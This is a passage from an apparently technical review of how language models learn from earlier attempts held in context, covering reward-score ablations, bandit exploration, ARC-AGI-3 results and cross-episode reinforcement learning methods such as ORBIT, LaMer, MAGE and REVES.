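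Song and colleagues also measured how much attention Qwen3-32B paid to each answer in a set when they changed only the answers' scores. Of 2,048 attention heads, 29% responded to the scores, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The scores therefore affect the model's attention, but they may not lead it to choose better answers.

### When the scores are wrong

Kwon and colleagues tested whether the scores matter by altering them while leaving the attempts unchanged. Their main experiment used Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 40 tasks each from HumanEval+, MBPP+ and ScienceWorld. The first two benchmarks consist of programming problems scored by the share of unit tests passed. The model made 50 attempts at each programming problem, with up to ten earlier attempts in its context, and ten attempts at each ScienceWorld task.

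The scores in the context were correct, flipped so that the best attempts had the lowest scores, random, or missing. The model did clearly better with correct scores than with an empty context, and it improved about as much with random scores or none. With flipped scores, it was still well above the empty-context baseline, but it did slightly worse on the programming problems than with correct scores.

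None of the differences in performance between correct scores and random or missing ones was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals are fairly wide. On HumanEval+, performance was 3.7 percentage points higher with correct scores than with missing ones (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0), so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit.

In such runs, a different score can lead to a different next attempt, which then becomes part of the context. To remove this effect, Kwon and colleagues gave the model the same five attempts under every condition and changed only the scores. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, which makes 360 pairs of a problem and a model:

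| Result with correct scores | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over an empty context | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but random or flipped scores did at least as well | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, and better than with random or flipped scores | 14 | 3.9% |

The classification makes the 3.9% figure look more conclusive than it is. Correct scores gave the best result in about 10% of the 147 pairs that improved. If the scores had no effect and ties never happened, correct scores would do best in at least a third of pairs by luck alone. Ties must therefore have been common, perhaps because the model solved some problems every time under all three conditions, which left no room for correct scores to help. In the longer runs with Qwen-3.5-9B, about half of the improved MBPP+ tasks did best with correct scores. The experiment shows that models can improve without correct scores, but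 it is weaker evidence that correct scores add nothing.

### Repeating what is in view

If a model learned from rewards in the way a reinforcement learning algorithm does, a high score should make it more likely to repeat an attempt and a low score less likely. Kwon and colleagues measured this with ten past attempts in the context of Qwen-3.5-9B. For an attempt τ at problem q, with memory M, they computed

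$$\Delta(\tau)=\log \pi(\tau\mid q,M)-\log \pi(\tau\mid q,M\setminus\{\tau\}),$$

averaged per token. This is the increase in the attempt's log probability when it is one of the attempts in view.

Showing the worst attempt without any scores raised its log probability by 0.416 per token, making each token about 1.5 times as likely. Adding scores changed this increase by at most 0.058, or about 14%. That largest change came from falsely giving the worst attempt the best score, which brought the increase to 0.474. With the correct low score, the increase was 0.360. The difference between these two cases is 0.114, about 27% of the increase without scores. The scores shifted the probability in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but too weakly to cancel the effect of showing the attempt.

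Actual repetition followed a similar pattern:

| Context | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with correct scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, but this attempt's score flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Adding a correct score to the best attempt raised repetition by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points from showing the attempt without a score. The attempt's position in the context mattered much more. When it came last, the model repeated it 13.2% of the time.

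Discouraging the model from repeating itself had little effect. With correct scores, 30.5% of its answers matched one of the ten attempts in its context. Marking all ten as failures lowered this to about 27%, and telling the model to try a meaningfully different direction left it at about 30%. Replacing the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong lowered it to about 12%. Filling an agent's context with its failed attempts to encourage new ones may therefore lead it to repeat them.

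One result in the paper's appendix suggests that reasoning helps. When the model wrote a short thought before answering, it repeated the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%. It may have reasoned about the scores or recognised the better program without them, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. The standard prompts asked for an answer without an explanation. The two GPT-5 models in the six-model test could still reason privately first, but they depended on correct scores no more often than the others.

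### Damaged attempts

Kwon and colleagues also damaged the attempts in the model's context by shuffling the middle lines of programs, splicing programs together and inserting random tokens that caused syntax errors. On MBPP+, Qwen-3.5-9B scored 0.245 with its original attempts, between 0.242 and 0.251 with the damaged versions, and 0.122 with attempts at a different problem. A scrambled program still contains useful names and fragments, which may be enough to point the model towards a suitable solution.

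Shuffling the actions also didn't lower scores in ScienceWorld. The average score was −38.6 with shuffled attempts and −42.2 with the real history (failed episodes can score as low as −100). Kwon and colleagues conclude that attempts must come from the task at hand, but the programming results support this better than the ScienceWorld results do. In ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task gave −43.0, about the same as the real history, perhaps because many of its tasks share the same actions. The comparison also doesn't include a test with an empty context, so it ranks the different memories but doesn't show how much any of them helped.

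The two groups agree that past attempts help and that models read the scores, but removing the scores hurt performance in Song and colleagues' tests and barely mattered in Kwon and colleagues'. Several differences could explain this. Song and colleagues kept as many attempts in the context as would fit, reported the best result so far in these comparisons, and in Game of 24 scored each step, which shows where an attempt went wrong. The form of the score also matters, since flipping the scores did make the model worse in ScienceWorld when Kwon and colleagues replaced numbers with words from "failure" to "success". Flipping the scores in the abstract-writing task, where the model has little else to learn from, would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

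Kwon and colleagues limit their claims to raw histories of attempts and scores, and do not rule out a larger role for rewards in agents that keep summaries, written lessons or libraries of skills. The open models they tested had 4 to 9 billion weights. The others were mid-range commercial models, and none of the models tested is known to exceed 100 billion weights.

### Wrong labels and larger models

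Kwon and colleagues compare their result to a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues about ordinary in-context examples. Suppose a prompt shows ten film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and asks the model to label another. Min and colleagues found that such examples help even when the labels are random. The examples show the model what the inputs look like and what form the answer should take, and the model can often supply the right answer from its training. A reward attached to an attempt may work like the label on a review, with the context helping the model recognise a task it can already do. This is one of the two possibilities that Brown and colleagues left open for GPT-3.

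The 2022 finding does not hold equally for all models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that large models could follow consistently flipped labels that contradicted their training, while small models mostly kept to their prior knowledge. If the same is true of rewards, flipping them should do more damage in models larger than those Kwon and colleagues tested. Kwon and colleagues' results show no such trend within the range they tested. Five of their six models depended on correct scores in only two of 60 problems each, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did so in four. But GPT-5-mini benefited from past attempts in 39 problems and Llama-3.1-8B in only ten, so the stronger model used its experience more without relying more on the scores.

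Records of past attempts can greatly improve performance on longer tasks. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of earlier attempts that typically exceeded 80,000 tokens. Success on 749 software tasks rose from 5.3% to 76.4%, and the average score in six text adventures rose from 18.5 to 45.6. But the software records included a successful attempt, which the agent could copy. The text adventures are a better test, though agents can also score in them by repeating commands that earned points before. Both results came from in-house models.

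### Exploring without being trained to

The tests described so far supply the model with experience. An agent that has to gather its own must also explore, trying options whose value it doesn't know, and training on text prediction does not reward that. Bandit problems test exploration while requiring few other skills.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on multi-armed bandit problems. In the main version, the best of five arms paid on 60% of pulls and each of the others on 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 pulls. In more than 60% of the games, it tried the best arm a few times and then never returned to it. A greedy player fails in the same way, because one unlucky pull can make it abandon the best arm permanently. Other models and prompts led to the opposite failure, pulling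 all the arms about equally often throughout the game.

Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with a prompt that combined a hint to explore, a summary of how often it had pulled each arm and the arm's average reward, and an instruction to reason before choosing. With this prompt, it earned about as much as Thompson sampling. It failed when given the raw list of pulls instead of the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that models might need further training to explore in complex settings, where such a summary is hard to write.

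That finding describes models from 2023. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), two models with 8 billion weights still explored too little, but Qwen3-14B explored about as well as Qwen3-32B. The paper's main finding is that the names of the options bias exploration. Names in a bandit are unrelated to payouts, so this bias must come from associations the model learned in training. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a training-free way to make language models explore more, still treats Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound algorithm as upper-bound references. By 2026, language models no longer generally failed to explore, but whether they explored sensibly still depended on the model and on how the problem was worded.

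### Unfamiliar games

The most prominent test of adaptation in leading models is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and is not told the rules, the goal or the controls. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. The score counts every action on first exposure, including those spent exploring (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

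*Schema* (2026), which describes an agent for these games, gives the formula. An agent that clears the first k of a game's L levels scores

$$\frac{1}{W_L}\,\min\left(W_k,\;\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,e_l\right),\qquad e_l=\min\left(1.15,\,(h_l/a_l)^2\right),$$

where Wₙ is the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, h is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and a is the agent's. Suppose a game has three levels and the human baseline is 20 actions for each. An agent that finishes the first level in 20 actions and the second in 40, then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 × 0.25)/6, or 25%. Because efficiency is squared, an agent that needs ten times as many actions as the human earns only 1% of a level's value.

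Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost perfect within a few months. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out the rule behind it. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level with a wrong idea of what clicking did. It kept acting on that idea in the second level, where the idea no longer worked, and never recovered.

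By September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard software and 99.9% with software that keeps the model's private reasoning between requests. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the same kind of software.

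Several companies' models now reach this level on the 25 public games. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) tested two versions of GPT-6.2 (Sol and Astra) and two Claude models (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) under four conditions. In some conditions, the agent wrote and tested a small program that simulates the game. Every combination of model and condition averaged at least 98.68%. They warn that headline scores also depend on the software around the model and on reruns. For instance, the *Schema* agent's 98.98% comes from rerunning weak games and keeping the better result, which reintroduces the problem of cumulative success.

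### Adaptation or prior skill

A model that solves these games in fewer actions than people must be learning something during the run, since the rules are hidden and differ from game to game. The scores do not measure how much of the success comes from that learning, because a player with better eyesight, more puzzle experience or better planning would also score higher after learning the same facts.

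*DiG-bench* (2026) provides evidence that some of the early difficulty with ARC-AGI-3 was visual and spatial. Its developers wrote five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. The logic isn't identical, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. Still, a low score on the originals could reflect trouble reading the grid as well as trouble learning.

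Comparing a model with and without its earlier reasoning comes closer to isolating the role of context. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard software, which carries over only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 98.4% when all its reasoning carried over. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect from keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing long contexts. As with the robot hand's memory wipes, performance falls when the model loses part of its record. But the lost reasoning includes plans and half-finished calculations as well as discoveries about the game, so the drop does not measure learning alone.

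Lehmann and colleagues could assess what an agent had learned more directly, by checking its simulation of the game against what had actually happened. In tests with Claude Opus 4.8, repairing the simulation automatically after each failed check made it much more accurate, but the agent scored lower (83.07%) than when it decided for itself when to ask for a simulation or a repair (88.49%). A more accurate simulation doesn't guarantee a higher score, because it may still leave out the goal of the game, and consulting it doesn't always improve the next move.

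Run and Ding's test would be cleaner because it changes only the context. The same model would start a late level with an empty context, its record of the earlier levels, or a record from a version of the game with different rules. If the model did equally well in all three runs, it would be relying on skills it already had.

Even a clear result would not show where the ability came from. The makers of the leading models do not disclose whether training included repeated attempts at the same task with reward counted across them. It is also unclear whether the older commercial models that Song and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues tested were trained this way. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains more generally that outsiders know little about how that system works.

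Some openly described systems are unclear cases too. Frieder (2026) reports in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that an agent built on an open model scored 75.56% on the public competition leaderboard. During play, the agent learns only through its context and its own files, where it records confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. But one of the submitted versions switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning. An ARC-AGI-3 game is also one long run with several levels, so even training on isolated episodes can reward the early exploration the game calls for, as it can in a maze.

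## Comparisons of training on single attempts with training across attempts

The most direct way to measure what training across attempts adds is to train two copies of the same open language model, one to succeed on isolated attempts and the other to succeed over several attempts at the same task, and then give both several attempts at new problems. Several groups have run versions of this experiment since late 2025. Training across attempts usually produced better results, but the two methods differ in more than their rewards.

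### Two unfamiliar games

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Each game hides something from the player, such as a word or an opponent's habits. Their method, ORBIT, has the model play three episodes of the same game with the full record of earlier episodes in its context. The reward is the number of episodes it wins, which is the RL² objective without a discount between episodes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on the same games with a reward for winning a single episode.

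ORBIT updates the weights with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several runs on the same task. If four runs of a game end with 0, 1, 1 and 2 wins, the average is 1, so training makes every action in the run with 2 wins more likely and every action in the run with none less likely. If the run with 2 wins lost its first episode, the moves in that episode also become more likely.

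The two test games did not appear in training. In Maze, the model sees only its immediate surroundings and has nine moves per episode. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per episode at a hidden sequence. Lin and colleagues used 256 versions of each game and measured success in the third episode:

| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on games | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single-episode training | 0.45 | 0.21 |
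| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

ORBIT's advantage over single-episode training is large in Mastermind and much smaller in Maze, where single-episode training produced a gain of 0.23 and ORBIT a gain of 0.33. If each model played each maze once, the standard error of the 0.10 difference is about 0.04, excluding variation between training runs.

Single-episode training made the model worse at Mastermind. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a limited capacity for adaptation. But this training never included records of earlier episodes, and by the third test episode the model had two of them in its context. The unfamiliar input alone could have lowered its score.

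Some of the third-episode successes may be repeats of earlier wins. Play continues after a win and the task stays the same, so a model that has found the hidden sequence once can enter it again. Doing so still uses the context, but it is easier than learning from a loss.

Lin and colleagues also counted the new states each model visited after failing (in a maze, squares it had not been on before). After a failed first episode, the original model visited 1.64 new states in the second, the single-episode model 4.11 and the ORBIT model 4.69. Single-episode training, which gives no reward across episodes, therefore produced about 81% of ORBIT's gain over the original model. After two failures, the figures were 0.94, 1.27 and 1.48. Lin and colleagues conclude that ORBIT taught the model to try something different after failing. The evidence is modest, because ORBIT's lead is small and each model's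 average covers only the tasks that model had failed.

In one maze, the ORBIT model summarised its two failed routes before choosing a new one. Lin and colleagues write that such behaviour emerged from the training objective alone, without an instruction to reflect, but their prompt told the model to "leverage information gathered from earlier episodes to succeed faster".

Larger models gained more from ORBIT. Across models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, success in the third episode rose most with size, while success in the first changed little and sometimes fell for the largest model. This would be expected if larger models used the first episode to gather information. For this comparison, Lin and colleagues picked the saved version of each model with the best third-episode success, which makes later episodes look somewhat better than they would in a fresh test.

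### Equal numbers of attempts

Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison in December 2025 with Qwen3-4B and a method called LaMer. It credits an action at step t of episode n with

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)},$$

where the first term is the reward from that step to the end of the episode, each g₀ in the sum is the total reward of a later episode, and γ is the cross-episode discount. Episodes are numbered from 0 to N−1, with N = 3 and, by default, γ = 0.6.

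After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. Both go into its context, and training rewards the reflection according to how the next attempt turns out. The trial ends at the first success.

To match the amount of experience, Jiang and colleagues ran eight trials of up to three attempts per problem for LaMer and 24 independent attempts for single-attempt training. LaMer still took about twice as long, because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and its single-attempt results come from the best of the single-attempt algorithms they tested. In Webshop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

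| Training and memory | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt, first try | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| Single-attempt, within three tries, no memory | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Single-attempt, within three tries, with memory | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer, first try | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| LaMer, within three tries | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

The paper's headline gains of 11 points in Sokoban, 19 in Minesweeper and 14 in Webshop compare LaMer with a single-attempt model that has no access to its earlier attempts. An appendix makes the comparison fairer by giving that model its earlier attempts and reflections too. LaMer's lead then shrinks to 8.0 points in Sokoban and 14.0 in Minesweeper, and grows slightly to 15.1 in Webshop. Memory at test time therefore explains about a third of the original gap in Sokoban, a little over a quarter in Minesweeper and none of it in Webshop.

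More varied play may explain some of the rest. Without memory, the single-attempt model solved 6% of the Minesweeper boards it had failed on its first try, probably because it played in much the same way again. LaMer solved 40% of the boards it had failed. Jiang and colleagues found that single-attempt training made the model's play less varied and that LaMer preserved more of the original variety. Varied attempts make retries more successful even for a model that doesn't use its record. Wiping the LaMer model's memory between attempts would show how much of its improvement depends on the record.

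The lower first-try scores in Minesweeper and Webshop seem to result from exploration. They could also result from less practice at first attempts, since only eight of LaMer's 24 attempts per problem started from an empty context.

In one case, training across attempts mostly improved the first try. With Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, LaMer solved 17.6% of Sokoban puzzles on the first try and 20.3% within three, compared with 5.9% and 6.3% for single-attempt training. LaMer already led by 11.7 points before the model had any experience of the puzzle, and its lead grew to only 14 points over three tries. In Minesweeper, its lead with the same model grew from 8.6 to 23.4 points.

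The best discount depended on the environment. A value of about 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 in Minesweeper. Mines stay in the same place from one attempt to the next, so even a fatal click gives the model information it can use later. A Sokoban board is fully visible from the start, which leaves less to discover. The discount at which exploring became worthwhile on the two-arm machine described earlier also depended on how useful the discovery would be.

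Jiang and colleagues also varied what the model remembered, training a separate version for each kind of memory. These are the percentages solved within three tries:

| Memory | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of attempts | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone did best on every task, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. In the Sokoban column, LaMer with records but no reflections did worse than single-attempt training without any memory, which shows that credit across attempts isn't enough by itself.

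LaMer's advantage extended to new kinds of task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The models trained on four kinds of chore and were tested on two others. LaMer completed 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for single-attempt training, and 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The appendix's fairer comparison did not include these tasks.

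### Rewarding the last attempt

*MAGE* changes which attempts count. It rewards each episode with its improvement on the one before,

$$\mathcal{R}_n=R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1}),\qquad R(\tau_0)=0,$$

where R(τₙ) is the ordinary reward of episode n. Over three episodes, these rewards add up to R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃. Without a discount, the method therefore rewards only the final episode, as E-RL² does when the earlier episodes are for exploration, and failing early costs nothing.

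With MAGE's cross-episode discount of 0.6, the terms no longer cancel. If MAGE discounts later gains as LaMer does, an action in the first episode gets credit for 0.4R₁ + 0.24R₂ + 0.36R₃, so the first episode's result has the largest weight. The paper's formula, read literally, counts the third gain twice, which makes the weights 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72. Under both readings, the agent still has a reason to succeed in the first episode.

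The developers also trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer's objective and with single-attempt reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the last attempt:

| Task | Single-attempt | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Webshop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |

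Tic-tac-toe is the best test of adaptation here, because the hidden information is the opponent's style of play. In that game, both methods that train across attempts were far ahead. Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, is a weak test because simple prompting without any training scored 64.8%, close to the 65.6% that the developers give as the highest achievable score.

In the MAGE experiments, LaMer fell behind single-attempt training on Sokoban and Webshop, the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues had found. The model could reason at length before acting in these experiments, whereas Jiang and colleagues had switched this mode off. LaMer may also have been less carefully tuned in the rerun. So the benefit of adding up rewards across attempts depends on training details that neither group has identified.

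### Correcting mistakes within one answer

A model that reasons at length can make and abandon several attempts before it gives an answer. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a text-predicting model. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the model was rewarded only for the accuracy and format of its output. Its answers grew longer during training, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait".

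The reward had no term specifically for reconsidering, so this self-correction counts as emergent. But the correction and the final answer happen in the same episode, so a correction that leads to the right answer earns reward, as early exploration can in a long maze episode.

Others doubted that reinforcement learning had created the behaviour. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to the text-predicting model DeepSeek had started from. It already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that the ability to reflect appeared consistently during training on text. In one of its tests, the model receives a wrong line of reasoning followed by "Wait,"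 and has to recover. That cue hints at a mistake, so the test does not measure whether the model corrects itself unprompted.

Answers grow longer partly because the original version of GRPO divides an answer's effect on training by its length. If two wrong answers carry the same penalty of 1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, the penalty per token is 0.01 for the short answer and 0.001 for the long one, so training discourages long mistakes less. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this division. Wrong answers then stopped getting ever longer, and performance did not suffer.

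Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning that started from text-predicting models that rarely used the word. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the cases "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. Related phrases such as "hold on" did not take its place. The word usually came from training data. In OLMo-3, it was nearly absent after the main stage of pretraining and appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after a later stage that included written reasoning.

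Reinforcement learning can still change an inherited habit. In OLMo-3, it raised the use of "wait" from about 5 to nearly 13 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues also gave the model partial solutions, some correct and some with an inserted arithmetic error, and checked whether a word of doubt followed within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, these words better distinguished faulty solutions from correct ones, although the model also used them more readily in general. Because the study tracks words, it could miss corrections that the model makes without announcing them.

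Qu and colleagues tested whether a model's answers improve as it keeps reconsidering them. They took a 32-billion-parameter model related to DeepSeek-R1, split its reasoning at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and made it answer after each part. When the reasoning had six to ten parts, accuracy rose steadily. When it had more than forty, accuracy stopped rising and sometimes fell, and cutting the reasoning short and taking a majority vote among several answers did better than continuing.

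They conclude that rewarding only the outcome does not teach a model to make steady progress. The evidence is indirect, because this model was trained on written examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rather than directly with reinforcement learning.

Their remedy, meta reinforcement fine-tuning, is the progress bonus described earlier. They measure progress by interrupting the reasoning and making the model answer immediately. If the chance of a correct answer is 20% at the start and 50%, 40% and 90% after three successive parts, the bonuses are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. Within a single answer, the bonuses add up to the total change in the chance of success, so they mainly redistribute credit among its parts, much as *MAGE*'s gains do among episodes.

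The new method improved accuracy only slightly. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, one model with 1.5 billion weights went from 54.5% to 55.9%, compared with 55.0% under ordinary outcome-reward training. Another went from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0%. Qu and colleagues correctly describe these gains as two to three times those from outcome reward, but the difference is about one percentage point. The saving in computation was clearer, as the new method was about 1.5 times as token-efficient.

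### Training for the way people use a model

Programmers rarely stop at a model's first answer. They run the code, return the error message and ask again. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for this procedure. The model gets the problem, its previous answer and some feedback, and revises until an answer passes or it runs out of attempts. The training objective is the chance of succeeding within those attempts.

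Training only on first answers can fail to improve success across several attempts. Suppose two models each solve 30% of problems on the first attempt. The first model corrects 30% of its wrong answers when it revises them, and the second corrects 60%. After one revision, the first has solved 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of problems and the second 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. Single-attempt training scores the two models equally, so it does not favor the second. Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any budget of two or more attempts.

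This example also suggests a simple way to train. A run stops at its first success, so its total chance of success is the sum, over all attempts, of the chance of reaching an attempt times the chance of succeeding there. REVES therefore collects runs in which the model recovered from a wrong answer, turns each intermediate answer into a separate revision problem, and rewards the model only for the next answer. It also trains the model to judge whether an answer is correct. REVES compares this method with multi-turn training, which rewards a whole run of revisions and so gives wrong answers along the way the same credit as the final correct one.

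On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model revised with the help of public test cases. These are the percentages solved by Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Training | First answer | Up to 32 attempts with revision | Best of several independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt | 18.0 | 23.0 | 27.8 |
| Multi-turn | 19.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| REVES | 18.9 | 29.5 | 29.3 |

REVES did best at revision, although its first answers were no better than those from multi-turn training. If both procedures in the table allowed the same number of answers, the last column shows that the first two models would have done better with independent retries than with revision. REVES only made revision as good as independent retries.

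In mathematics, most of the benefit depended on stopping at a correct answer. REVES solved 45.7% of the AIME 2024 contest problems within 32 attempts, compared with 33.5% after single-attempt training, when the run stopped as soon as an answer matched the official solution. With four attempts and the model's own confidence as the signal to stop, REVES solved 19.6%, compared with 18.7% after single-attempt training.

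### Separating context from credit

In ORBIT, LaMer and *MAGE*, training across attempts makes two changes at once. The model practises with records of its earlier attempts in its context, and its actions get credit for later attempts. Single-attempt training includes neither. A model might therefore do better merely because it has learned to read long records, without having learned to give up anything for information. Telling these explanations apart requires a middle condition, with records in the context but no credit from later attempts:

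| Training | Earlier attempts in context | Credit from later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt | No | No |
| REVES, one variant of MAGE | Yes | No |
| ORBIT, LaMer, MAGE | Yes | Yes |

*MAGE* includes the most direct test. One variant kept the series of attempts and the memory but credited each episode only with its own result. The agent still improved from one attempt to the next, so adaptation did not require credit across attempts, but its final success rates were lower than those of the full method. The form of the credit also mattered. Adding up the rewards of all episodes, as LaMer does, worked well in ALFWorld but brought almost no improvement across attempts in Webshop.

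Rentschler and Roberts made the same separation earlier by setting the discount to zero while leaving the context unchanged. Performance fell sharply on Frozen Lake but only a little on bandits.

REVES is a less controlled example of the middle condition, because it also selects its training problems and adds practice in judging answers. It still did better than multi-turn training, which gives credit across attempts. This is probably because the model gets information without having to seek it, as with the robot hand. A failed program produces test results whether or not the model was trying to learn from them, so credit for later attempts helps less.

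In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues gave the single-attempt model a memory only at test time. The model had never practised reading records or writing reflections, so this test does not supply the middle condition. Training LaMer with a discount factor of zero would come closer, although each reflection would still earn reward based on the next attempt's result.

Memory can help a great deal even without such practice. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model attempted 109 tasks in four environments, including software repositories and databases. Keeping its experience in context raised its success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, the largest gain from any single method in a comparison that also included updating the weights by reinforcement learning. The experience came from other tasks in the same environment, so this kind of adaptation differs from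 retrying one task. Gains from memory also do not have to come from rewards. Kwon and colleagues found that models improved about as much when the scores in their records were random or missing.

One experiment held both the weights and the type of memory fixed. In Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *META-TTL*, one language model plays and another rewrites the player's instructions after each episode. Neither model's weights change. The outer loop improves only the text that tells the second model how to learn from the record, and it keeps a new version if performance over a series of episodes goes up. On three text adventures that played no part in this process, the score was 0.414, compared with 0.286 for the same pair of models with the original text and 0.228 for a player that never adapted. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives later episodes more weight.)

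Lou and colleagues argue from this that self-improvement is a skill that must be learned, not a by-product of general language ability. The results support a weaker claim, since the original text also brought some improvement on these games. Nobody had optimised that text for anything, so the experiment compares optimising for improvement across attempts with not optimising at all. A comparison closer to those in the other studies would use text optimised for the next episode alone.

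ORBIT would be a good place to add the missing condition, by training a third copy of the model on the same five games with full records in its context but crediting each episode only with its own result. If this copy also reached about 0.59 in Mastermind, familiarity with records would explain ORBIT's advantage there. If it stayed near 0.21, the advantage would have to come from the credit for later episodes.

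## Predicting and controlling adaptation

Developers who reward a model across several attempts decide directly how much credit an early action gets for later success. Those who train a model on text or on single attempts influence adaptation only indirectly, mainly through the data. Both kinds of training can reward behaviour that the developers never considered, so they still have to test the finished model.

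### What developers can set

The table lists the main levers and how well the evidence supports each one:

| Route | Lever | What it changes | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit meta-RL | Span of the reward | Whether early actions get credit for later episodes | Moderate: clear in theory, but results with language models conflict |
| Explicit meta-RL | Cross-episode discount | How much reward is worth giving up for information | Moderate: the best value varies by task, and some agents explore even at zero |
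| Explicit meta-RL | Memory boundary | How far back useful experience can reach | Strong: wiping the memory removed learned gains in the robot hand |
| Explicit meta-RL | Task set | Which hidden differences the agent learns to detect | Strong for similar tasks, weak for new kinds of task |
| Emergent | Training data | Whether using the context works better than stored answers | Strong in small models, weak for ordinary text |
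| Emergent | Model size | Room for both memorising and in-context learning | Mixed: the effect depends on which part of the network grows |
| Emergent | Training length | Whether in-context learning lasts | Strong in small models, weak in language models |
| Emergent | What the context retains | Which experience the model can use | Strong for performance, weaker for learning as such |

With explicit meta-RL, a developer can sometimes predict the best behaviour before training, though training may not produce it. On the machine with arms A and B, for example, a short calculation gives the discount factor below which trying B is not worthwhile.

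The task set also controls how readily an agent revises its predictions because, as Ortega and colleagues explain, the frequency of each training task acts as its prior probability. Suppose 90% of the training coins are fair and the rest land heads 90% of the time. After three heads in a row, an ideal predictor assigns a 39% probability to the coin being biased. If training had contained equal numbers of both coins, the predictor would assign 85%.

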